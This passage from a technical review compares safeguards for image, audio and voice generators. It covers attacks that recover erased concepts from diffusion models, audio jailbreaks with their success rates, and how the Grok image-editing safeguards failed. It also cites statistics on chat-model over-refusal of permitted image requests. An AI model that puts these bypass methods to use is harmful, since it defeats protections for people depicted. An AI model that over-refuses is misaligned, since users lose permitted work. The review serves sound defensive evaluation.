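Broad concepts are much harder to erase than a single artist's style. In Yin and colleagues' tests on models erased with S-GRACE, the UnlearnDiffAtk attack recovered violence in 38% of attempts and illegal activity in 73%, but never recovered Van Gogh's style. With ESD, another erasure method, the rates for violence and illegal activity were 79% and 85%. Violence has no single name or look, so an erasure method will probably miss some of the ways to produce it.

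It is hard to say which adversarially trained method resists prompt attacks best, because each new method ranks first in its own paper. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate, measured with NudeNet, was 13% against S-GRACE and 8% against AEGIS. But the same attack's rate against STEREO ranges from 14% to 31% across three papers, so differences of less than 17 percentage points between methods don't mean much.

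AdvUnlearn varies even more. Its 23% rises to 65% in Li and colleagues' comparison, probably because they applied it to the part of the model that predicts noise instead of the text encoder, which it normally trains. S-GRACE also trains only the text encoder. Yin and colleagues list as an advantage that the altered encoder also works in other generators built on the same one. But a user who can install an altered encoder can also put the original back, which would undo the erasure completely. A method that changes only the text encoder therefore gives an open model little more protection than the removable checker.

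### Learned embeddings

In an attack called CCE, someone with the model's weights uses pictures of the erased concept to train a new vector, in effect an invented word, until the model draws the concept in response. A hosted service that accepts only text is not directly exposed to this attack.

AdvUnlearn nearly stopped optimised prompts but did worst against learned embeddings, which succeeded 49% of the time. It had been trained against adversarial prompts, so this looks like the pattern from the Purple Problem, where training against one attack left the model open to another. On Van Gogh's style, learned embeddings succeeded 60% of the time against the original model, 44% against AdvUnlearn and only 4% against STEREO. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE is also vulnerable to learned embeddings.

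The table leaves out the original model's nudity figure of 3.5%. A model with nothing erased should be the easiest to attack, so something probably went wrong in that test, and the other figures in the column should be read with some caution.

### Text-free inversion

The TINA+ attack uses an empty text prompt throughout. The attacker starts with a picture of the erased concept and works backwards through the denoising steps to find the noise that the model would have turned into that picture. The attacker then gives this noise to the model with the concept erased and lets it generate normally.

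Going backwards is difficult because each step needs the noise prediction for a picture that the attacker hasn't yet worked out. The usual shortcut reuses the prediction from the step before, but the errors build up, especially without a prompt. TINA+ instead adjusts its guess up to 25 times per step until the guess is consistent with the prediction it produces.

Text-free inversion recovered nudity from ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO about as often as from the original model. For three celebrities, five prompt attacks never succeeded against STEREO, while inversion succeeded in 94%, 46% and 64% of attempts.

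Inversion poses very little threat, since the attacker must already have a picture of the forbidden thing and gets back something close to it. It is useful as a test of what the model still contains, but even then it can mislead. Xiang and colleagues found that unrestricted inversion could make a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, reproduce the target picture because the search had found noise that encodes it.

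They therefore penalise paths on which the noisy picture has far less energy (roughly, much smaller numbers) than in normal diffusion. They also skip the first tenth of the backward steps, where the method is least stable, by adding ordinary noise to the picture. They report that these changes suppress the false reconstructions in tests on a random model.

*VisualErase* is the only method in the table that defeats this probe. It edits pictures to remove the concept, for example by adding clothes, and trains the model to turn noisy versions of the originals into the edited ones, both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. For Van Gogh's style, inversion succeeded 66% of the time after training with only the prompt, and 2% of the time after training with only the empty prompt.

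The probe also runs on an empty prompt, so *VisualErase* may have blocked the route the probe uses without deleting the concept from the model. Retraining the model would be a harder test, but none of the study's seven attacks does this.

### Harmless fine-tuning

People often fine-tune open image models to add a subject or improve quality. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this can unintentionally bring back erased concepts. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with three kinds of object, and with unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning.

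| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

The detector recognises more than 99% of the original model's celebrity pictures, so harmless fine-tuning reversed nearly all of ESD's erasure of faces. In a test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, the model began generating them again after only 20 training steps on 250 pictures.

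Some fine-tuned models also generated erased objects that were not in the prompt. One produced a car, which the researchers had erased, when prompted for an aeroplane. Erased objects appeared unprompted with ESD, UCE and MACE on at least one set of objects.

UCE held up best under fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest this is because it maps the erased name directly to a general term and changes only the cross-attention layers. Its result on unsafe content was stable but poor, since two-thirds of those pictures were already unsafe before fine-tuning.

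UCE also does less well when someone is trying to undo it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used light fine-tuning designed to reactivate erased concepts, and concepts erased with either UCE or ESD came back with high visual fidelity. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not include AdvUnlearn or STEREO among their seven methods, and those two methods' strong results against prompts don't show that they would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

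Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain why concepts return. Their first bound concerns the gradient, which training uses to decide how to change the weights. They prove that the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in the erased directions has a size of at least

2 √(1 − αₜ) √γ

where 1 − αₜ is the share of noise in the picture at that step and γ is the overlap between the fine-tuning directions and the erased ones. If the noise share is 0.81 and the overlap is 0.01, the bound is 0.18.

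The paper concludes that some of the erased concept will inevitably return if the fine-tuning directions overlap at all with the concept's directions. The formula supports a weaker claim, because γ is the smallest overlap. If even one fine-tuning direction does not overlap with the erased concept, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

### Deleted, or cut off from its words?

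ESD clearly left the erased concepts in the weights. After fine-tuning, the model drew the 100 erased celebrities recognisably, though it can't have learned their faces from the fine-tuning pictures, which contained none of them. The same argument applies to EraseDiff and, more weakly, to MACE. Deeb and Roger's experiment with held-out facts supports the same conclusion about unlearning in language models.

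The evidence about UCE is less direct. Its erasure resists harmless fine-tuning, which fits the idea that UCE disconnects a person's name from their face without removing the face from the model, since training on pictures of other people wouldn't reteach what that name means. Deliberate fine-tuning brings the erased concepts back, but if the training pictures showed those concepts, the model may have partly learned them anew. For AdvUnlearn and STEREO, the main evidence that the concept remains is text-free inversion, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

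The difference between deleting a concept and disconnecting it from prompts matters most for open models. On a hosted service, disconnecting it from every prompt a user could type would be almost as good as deleting it.

### Damage to related concepts

Among the established methods, STEREO best resisted attacks using prompts and learned embeddings, with a moderate loss in image quality and prompt matching. In the *VisualErase* tests, erasing nudity with STEREO worsened FID from 14.0 to 15.7 and lowered the CLIP score from 26.6 to 25.3. Erasing one celebrity worsened FID to 18.3. *VisualErase* uses a different CLIP model from Dai and colleagues.

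As with unlearned language models, some erased models resist attacks only because they have become bad at generating images. Prompt attacks and learned embeddings all had a 0% success rate against SalUn, another method, but its FID was 31.1 (higher is worse). When Yin and colleagues removed the part of S-GRACE's training that protects other concepts, the success rate of attacks on nudity also fell to 0%, but the FID was 87.

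Average quality scores can hide damage to concepts close to the erased one. Dai and colleagues report a benchmark that scores how well models still draw related objects after an erasure. The original model scores 92, UCE scores 67, and ESD, MACE and AdvUnlearn score between 54 and 55. UCE did worse than ESD on a different benchmark, where a classifier recognised the other objects 39% of the time after UCE erased an object and 56% of the time after ESD did. UCE's FID in the standard test was almost the same as the original model's, so FID did not reveal this damage.

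Erasing one celebrity while sparing similar ones is also hard, and Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as unsolved in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*. They propose limiting how far training can move the erased concept from a general term such as "person".

These methods can also remove too little. After a developer erases "mammal", a user may still be able to get one by asking for a poodle. On a test of requests for specific examples of an erased concept, where lower is better, the original model scores 92 and the weight-editing methods score 81 to 84.

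### Newer generators

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has under a billion parameters in the part that predicts noise. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) reports the standard nudity count for FLUX.1, an open transformer-based generator with 12 billion parameters. FLUX.1 comes in a full version, dev, and a faster version, schnell. The percentages show the reduction in the count relative to each original model.

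| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 dev | FLUX.1 schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 751 | 605 | 612 |
| ESD | 55 (93%) | 506 (16%) | 426 (30%) |
| UCE | 165 (78%) | 173 (71%) | 364 (41%) |
| MACE | 123 (84%) | 256 (58%) | – |
| EraseAnything | – | 199 (67%) | 408 (33%) |

The older methods mostly work poorly on FLUX.1. ESD was the best of the three on Stable Diffusion but the worst on FLUX.1 dev. One reason is that FLUX.1 processes words and picture together, so it has no separate cross-attention layers to edit. Another is that FLUX.1 schnell runs at a fixed guidance setting, which doesn't suit methods that train with reversed guidance. Even EraseAnything, which was designed for this kind of generator, left a third of the detections on dev and two-thirds on schnell.

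Poor tuning may explain some of the shortfall, since the older methods have no recommended settings for FLUX.1. But ESD also had little effect on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. Yin and colleagues found nudity in 11.3% of pictures from the original SDXL, 10.3% with ESD and 5.4% with S-GRACE.

All these counts come from ordinary prompts. The TINA+ study reports that text-free inversion works on more than one architecture, so there is no sign that erasure is more thorough in newer generators. FLUX.1 dates from 2024, so a developer releasing a newer model would need to test erasure on that model.

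### Guidance during generation

An operator can also steer image generation without changing the model's weights. SHIFT compares the model's activations on prompts with and without a concept, then subtracts the difference as the model generates each image. It cut detections to 152 on dev and 105 on schnell, fewer than any weight-editing method in the same tests.

Guidance also did well on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Dai and colleagues' method finds words related to the erased concept and removes their meaning from the prompt's vectors. It left 25 detections, compared with 55 for ESD. An earlier method of this kind left 46, but it could move an erased object's properties onto neighbouring objects. For example, erasing the car from "a yellow car and a green tree" could turn the tree yellow.

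Meng and colleagues check the picture instead of the prompt. Subtracting the predicted noise partway through generation gives a rough preview of the finished picture, and a detector checks this preview at two points. If it finds the concept, the later steps replace it with something else. This can catch a prompt like "A woman looking seductive", which doesn't mention nudity but can produce it. Meng and colleagues report that with this method, most concepts appeared in no more than 5% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

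Guidance looks like the better choice for a hosted service, since it performs at least as well on these counts and the operator can adjust it without retraining. As with erasure, though, each method's own developers ran the comparison. Guidance offers almost no protection for an open model, because the concept stays in the weights and the user can turn the steering off. Konovalova and colleagues say they designed SHIFT for hosted use.

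### Removing pictures from the training set

A developer can also remove unwanted pictures before training, so the model never learns the concept. Yin and colleagues object that retraining a model costs far too much and that heavy filtering makes the model worse at general tasks. The cost objection is a good one for existing models, but it is weaker when a developer is about to train a new model anyway.

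The attack and fine-tuning comparisons above don't include a model trained on filtered pictures, so they don't show whether filtering lasts longer than erasure. There is some reason to expect it would. Harmless fine-tuning restored models' ability to draw erased celebrities because the faces were still in the weights, and a model that had never seen those faces would have no such ability to restore. Filtering also gave the most lasting protection in O'Brien and colleagues' language models.

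That protection depended partly on how much specialised text an attacker had to find. A model probably needs far fewer examples to learn a face or a painting style than to learn weapons biology, and suitable pictures are easy to find. Filtering should therefore be better at preventing a concept from returning by accident than at stopping a determined user with a small collection of pictures.

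## What image services report about their prompt and image checks

A company that hosts an image generator can check every request and every picture, so it doesn't have to rely on erasing concepts from the weights. OpenAI's April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports results for both checks on the same pictures. The figures are the company's own, but they allow a more direct comparison of the two checks than most companies' safety documents do.

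### Two checks on the same pictures

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules, on subjects such as violence and sex, and generated a picture from each. An automated grader judged every picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to classify the picture as a violation or not. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating pictures each check would have caught on its own.

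OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it generates a picture. That mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more, for a total of 6,944 pictures.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
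| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Unsafe share of all pictures after checks | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The image check did better than the prompt check in both modes, and in thinking mode the prompt check missed more than half of the violating pictures. This fits the results of the Purple Problem, where checking the output was the only defence that worked.

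The comparison slightly favours the image check, because the grader also judged the picture. An ambiguous prompt can lead to a safe or an unsafe picture, and a prompt check has to classify the prompt without the picture. The image check is also a different model from the prompt check. It is a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's policies, so some of its lead may come from being the better model.

Actual recall could be lower than reported. The grader and the image check apply the same company's policies, and if both overlook the same kind of violation, the picture counts as safe. OpenAI doesn't report how often people agreed with the grader.

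### Whether the checks miss the same pictures

A second check is worth most when it catches what the first one misses. If the two checks erred independently, the share of violating pictures that slipped past both would be the product of their separate miss rates:

- Instant mode: 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%
- Thinking mode: 23.1% × 52.2% = 12.0%

The actual miss rates were 3.9% in instant mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. Independent errors would have produced about 20 missed pictures in instant mode and about 56 in thinking mode, and the actual counts were 27 and 58. The errors were therefore close to independent, though the gap in instant mode is on the edge of what chance could produce.

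In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image check missed, so it added a lot even though it was the weaker of the two checks. Its 69% catch rate on those pictures was not far below its 78% rate on the pictures that the image check caught.

The prompt check and the image check use different information, as Anthropic's probe and classifier do. An explicit prompt can produce an ambiguous picture, and a mild prompt can produce one that is plainly a violation.

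These prompts were fixed, so the near-independence of the two checks might not hold against an attacker who adapted to both. The thinking-mode figure is also less certain than one based on 464 independent pictures would be, because the prompt check presumably gave the same verdict each time OpenAI repeated a prompt.

### What the model's own training added

The share of violating pictures was 70% lower in thinking mode, which OpenAI attributes to training that teaches the model to turn a bad request into a safe one. But users would have seen almost the same share of unsafe pictures in both modes.

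| Per 1,000 pictures generated | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 220 | 67 |
| Stopped by the checks | 211 | 58 |
| Shown to the user | 9 | 8 |

Thinking mode produced 153 fewer violating pictures per 1,000 than instant mode, but the number that got past the checks hardly changed. If the checks had caught 96.1% of violating pictures, as they did in instant mode, fewer than three per 1,000 would have got past them.

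The checks' recall most likely fell because the model recognises and transforms the same blatant requests that they would have caught, leaving them with the subtle ones, though OpenAI doesn't test this. Thinking mode can also search the web and expand a short prompt into a detailed plan, so it may produce some violations that the user's words don't reveal. That would explain why recall fell much further for the prompt check than for the image check.

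The checks faced a harder set of pictures and users were no worse off, so the drop in recall from 96.1% to 87.5% is misleading on its own.

The training is still useful. If both checks failed completely, 6.7% of the pictures from these prompts would be violations instead of 22.0%. When the model transforms a request, the user also gets a picture instead of a refusal, though it may not be the one they wanted. OpenAI doesn't report how often thinking mode alters permitted requests.

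### The cost of refusals in the chat model

A year earlier, OpenAI did measure refusals of permitted requests. In GPT-4o's image generation, the chat model received the request first and could refuse to call the image generator. Classifiers then checked the prompt and the finished picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the system one score for not producing unsafe output and another for not refusing permitted requests, both with and without the chat model's refusals. Higher is better for both scores.

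| Test set | Not unsafe, checks only | Not unsafe, with refusals | Not over-refusing, checks only | Not over-refusing, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by people | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Attacks written by a model | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On attacks written by people, the refusals removed about a third of the unsafe output that remained after the checks, but they more than doubled over-refusal, from 0.059 to 0.144. For most uses of an image generator, that reduction in unsafe output doesn't justify refusing so many more harmless requests.

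Most of the added over-refusal involved violent, abusive and hateful imagery. For that imagery, the refusals raised the safety score from 0.914 to 0.952 but lowered the score for not over-refusing from 0.917 to 0.795. OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings and tried to prevent graphic, photorealistic violence in certain contexts. A chat model that has seen only the request can't easily tell which kind of picture will result. The refusals changed both scores less for erotic content.

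On the real-world prompts, by contrast, both scores moved by only 0.003, so the refusals had almost no benefit or drawback. These prompts also produced more unsafe output than the attacks did, which OpenAI doesn't explain. They probably aren't a fair sample of ordinary requests, because OpenAI drew them from across its safety categories, though it describes them as representative of production. It doesn't say how many prompts it used.

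The scores aren't simple proportions either, since one test with 25 examples had a safety score of 0.999, which no count out of 25 can give. The scores may be averages over repeated runs or graded judgements, so small differences between them don't mean much.

Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal also depends on the service's current policy. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E models used technical blocks to prevent any picture of a public figure. With GPT-4o, OpenAI began allowing pictures of adult public figures, with a way for them to opt out. Refusing to draw a senator, which had been correct, therefore became an error. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes this as a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach. At the same launch, OpenAI added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist, so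 refusing those requests counts as correct.

### Sexual content depends on blocking

OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 breaks the results down by subject. It covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. The table shows what happened when OpenAI tested Sunburst with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
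| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

In most categories, at least three-quarters of the prompts produced a safe picture without being blocked. For sexual content only a tenth did, even though OpenAI filters explicit material out of the training data. The service relies almost entirely on the checks to keep that category safe, so a fault in them would do far more harm there than in a category such as political imagery.

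It is less clear how many harmful pictures the generator would have produced without the checks. OpenAI calls the middle outcome "unsafe generation blocked", but defines it as any prompt that its moderation blocked so that no picture appeared. Some of those prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

The small percentages also come from small numbers of prompts. The sexual-content figures are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, one of which produced an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate could be nearly 3%. The perfect score for extremism is consistent with a set of just 39 prompts.

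The wrongdoing category had the highest share of unsafe pictures shown. Its figures are consistent with 245 prompts, of which 25 were blocked and seven led to unsafe pictures being shown, so the checks missed more than a fifth of what they should have stopped. A picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary, so it can be harder to spot than nudity.

Overall, Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts, Flare for 1.41% and the older Images 2.0 for 1.64%. The differences in this rate were not statistically significant, either overall or in any category. The figure for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.9% that OpenAI reported for the same product in April, so figures from different cards aren't comparable. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6.

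### False refusals and other missing figures

Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card gives a false-refusal rate, so a service that blocked every request would get a perfect safety score in both. OpenAI could have reported this rate, as it did for GPT-4o.

OpenAI could report more even from the data it collected for the 2.0 card. In instant mode, 2,427 of the 3,112 prompts led to a picture that the grader judged safe. OpenAI reports how the prompt check treated the other 685 prompts, but not how many of the 2,427 the check would have blocked. In Microsoft's test of one text filter, most of the requests that the input check blocked would have received a safe answer anyway, and the same could be true of OpenAI's prompt check.

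The omission matters because even a low error rate would affect many requests. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says people create more than three billion images a week with its products. If the checks wrongly refused one in every thousand permitted requests, they would block about three million a week.

OpenAI tested its 2.0 image check on 772 pictures related to dangerous biology. It reported only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text systems, without giving figures for either.

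OpenAI also doesn't report separate results for edits to photographs of real people. In the 2.5 card, requests based on uploaded images and compromising pictures of real people fall under "Other", together with religious satire and jailbreak attempts.

### Dialect and the prompt check

A prompt check may also treat people differently because of how they write. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this in *Not Safe for All* with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, 2,216 of which asked for harmful pictures. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each prompt in five other varieties of English, then ran all the versions through three text filters.

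NSFW-T is a small open classifier, and LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts. The third filter was OpenAI's moderation service, which the researchers used only on the text.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmful prompts caught | OpenAI moderation: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
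| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

One harmless prompt described a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T scored it 0.07 in Standard American English and 0.69 in African American English, so the second version would have been blocked.

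To test whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until the text differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so a general sensitivity to odd spelling does not explain its reaction to the dialects.

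The results for the other two filters are weaker evidence of a specific bias. Typos alone reproduced more than half of the moderation service's drop on Jamaican English. LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects, which is a good result even if the reason for it is bad, though Kim, Choi and Kim count it as a failure. It also flagged 8.1% of harmless African American prompts, up from 3.8%, which is a real drawback.

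The moderation service's loss of up to 4.6 points is small next to the 70% of harmful prompts it missed in Standard American English.

The study's largest effect, that of NSFW-T on Chicano English, rests on its least certain translations. The harmless Chicano prompts scored 0.61 for similarity to their originals, compared with 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category. The similarity model may handle the dialect poorly. Translating the prompts back suggested that they had kept their meaning, but no native speakers checked the translations.

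The dialect of the prompt made almost no difference to the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated. Two classifiers that scored only the images gave nearly the same average scores for every dialect. This is a good argument for image checks, since they don't use the text of the prompt.

Safeguards that act during generation differed in the same way. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the text, distorted 20% of harmless pictures in Standard American English and 40–50% in the dialects. Distortion was measured as a drop in how well the picture matched the request, so some of it may be ordinary loss of quality. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture instead, distorted less than 1% in every variety, but it prevented much less harm. More than three-quarters of the harmful pictures it was meant to correct were still harmful, according to one classifier.

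Retraining with a small amount of dialect data seems to fix the problem. A classifier trained only on Standard American English had false-positive rates that differed by 11 percentage points on average between that variety and the dialects. With 1% of the training data in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1. However, the retrained classifiers' accuracy was above 99%, which is suspiciously high for such a difficult task. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the collection. Kim, Choi and Kim also couldn't test any commercial image service directly.

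### Grok's image editing

The clearest failure of a deployed service came from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. On December 23–24, 2025, xAI added a button that let people edit pictures on X, including pictures of other users. Within days, people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

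xAI told Canadian investigators that Grok had input and output filters, including classifiers that looked for keywords such as "child", and that the company compared images with databases of known abuse material. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported this in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an official finding under the country's privacy law for businesses.

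Checking images against a list of known ones can't catch a new image, and keywords are easy to avoid. The companies said that "adversarial users" got round the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". But the nonprofit AI Forensics found in *Grok Unleashed Updated* that users didn't need to circumvent anything, because simple and direct requests worked. If that is right, the filters failed to stop the kind of request that input checks usually handle best.

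The Commissioner found that the companies had no valid consent from the people depicted, and that a reasonable person would consider it inappropriate to use their images in this way. The companies also released the feature without properly assessing its risks. X's privacy assessment didn't cover the new image model, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, eight months after the model launched. xAI never separately assessed the Grok account that replies in public threads, where most of the problems occurred. In its general assessment, xAI rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards, and didn't consider that large numbers of people might try to generate them at once.

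The repairs were slow and uneven. The companies began investigating on December 28 but blocked such requests to the public account only on January 8 and in Grok's other versions only on January 14. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of sampled pictures showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by mid-January. That is a large improvement on X, though minimal clothing isn't always a violation. Grok's website and app still allowed pictures that were far more explicit. Later that month, CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reported that the problem persisted on both.

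X gave the Commissioner one measure of success, a fall of about half in "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but didn't say what number had halved. xAI gave no measurements for the standalone app. OpenAI's cards have large gaps, but they do give the number of test pictures and the number missed. X and xAI promised the Commissioner quarterly reports with statistics, but the Commissioner concluded in June that they hadn't shown that their new safeguards worked.

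Other regulators are still deciding. In January, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In early December, she described the case as still undecided. An investigation by the British regulator Ofcom was also open in October, with no finding on X's duties concerning illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

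Edited photos are hard to judge from the finished picture alone. A service may permit a picture of a woman in a bikini if she is fictional or posted it herself, but prohibit it if someone made it from her work photograph. The check also needs the original photograph and the request, and even those don't show whether she agreed to the edit.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation, it refused all edits to realistic photographs of children. It built a classifier to recognise such photographs and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children. It also labelled about a fifth of the adults as children, so some adults would have been unable to edit their own photographs. Given what happened on X, refusing those adults looks like a much smaller error than allowing edits to photographs of children.

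## Evidence from speech, voice and music systems

The output of a voice system can be harmful because of its words or its sound. Weapons instructions are as dangerous written down as read aloud, so a text classifier can catch them from a transcript. But if a scammer has a system imitate a man's daughter asking him for money, the transcript shows an ordinary request. A transcript of a copied song includes the lyrics but not the melody or the singer's voice.

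Most of the evidence concerns spoken requests for forbidden content.

### Why refusals carry over from text to speech

Some voice systems transcribe the user's speech and pass the text to an ordinary language model. Others use an audio model that processes the sound directly. Developers usually build an audio model by attaching a speech encoder, which turns sound into vectors, to a language model that has already had refusal training.

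Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that refusals of spoken requests depend mostly on the inherited language model. They had a synthetic voice read 588 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to five audio models. Like Arditi and colleagues, they looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two kinds. They erased it at one place at a time and measured how far the model still leaned towards refusing:

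G = log Σ exp(z), over refusal openers − log Σ exp(z), over compliance openers

Here z is the score the model gives to a possible first token. Refusal openers include "I'm" and "Sorry", and compliance openers include "Sure" and "Here". If G is positive, the model leans towards refusing.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, erasing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the average G from 6.85 to −0.25. Erasing a similar direction at the point where audio enters the language model changed G by only about 0.01. The other four models showed the same contrast. A direction calculated from typed prompts was 99% as effective on speech as one calculated from speech.

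Some of the effect came from wording, because only the harmless prompts followed templates. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the drop at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. A change in the first word also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Erasing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

Still, the result helps explain why refusal training on text often works on speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model scored 0.95 for avoiding unsafe output on typed prompts and 0.93 on the same prompts read aloud. For not over-refusing, it scored 0.81 on typed prompts and 0.82 on spoken ones. OpenAI also saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards.

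Refusals don't always carry over from text to speech this well. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models with 246 harmful requests. On average, 17.0% of the requests succeeded when typed and 21.5% when spoken. LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both use continuous speech encoders, but the success rate rose from 9.6% to 58.9% for LLaMA-Omni and only from 6.9% to 7.3% for Qwen2-Audio. The speaker's sex and accent made little difference on average. Human recordings gave about the same results as synthetic ones, which is reassuring because nearly all these studies use synthetic speech.

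### Transcribing speech or hearing it directly

*AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark for audio models, compared the two designs on a set of voice jailbreaks originally developed against GPT-4o.

| System | Design | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024) | Hears audio | 99.4% |
| Whisper and GPT-4o | Transcribes first | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe and GPT-4o | Transcribes first | 97.8% |
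| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hears audio | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Hears audio | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Hears audio | 25.0% |

For OpenAI's systems, the design made almost no difference. The percentages are consistent with a set of 180 prompts, so the top three rows differ by at most three prompts. *AHELM* points out that OpenAI may have patched this particular attack. The benchmark didn't pair any Gemini models with a transcriber, so it can't show whether transcribing first would have helped them.

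Liao, Chiu and colleagues ran a better test in *AEGIS* (2026), keeping the same model, Qwen2-Audio, and adding a transcriber. This study of audio defences is unrelated to the image-erasure method of the same name. Transcription cut unsafe answers from 42% to 3% on jailbreaks spread across a dialogue between several speakers, but raised them from 17% to 31% on a set that included other languages and harmful words spelled out letter by letter. It made almost no difference on a third set. A clean transcript may make an obscured request easier to understand, and a weakly trained model will then answer it.

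A transcript can also leave out speech, and a text classifier can't flag words missing from the transcript. *AHELM* found that GPT-4o Transcribe often omitted parts of sitcom dialogue with long pauses. However, dedicated transcribers handled background noise better than most of the audio models did.

The models in *AHELM* all date from mid-2025 or earlier. OpenAI has since released GPT-Live and GPT-Realtime-2, which *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-class reasoning. On difficult prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safe handling of illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for the previous voice model. On self-harm, the scores were 0.96 and 0.89. But OpenAI built the test around cases the older models handled poorly, which favours the new one. OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-Live refuses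 permitted requests.

### Defences at the input, in the model and at the output

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on ten open models. VoiceShield is an input classifier built on the speech recogniser Whisper, and the second defence is a system prompt telling the model to be careful, which relies on the model's own ability to refuse. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the table gives averages over the ten models.

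| | No defence | Input classifier | Defensive prompt |
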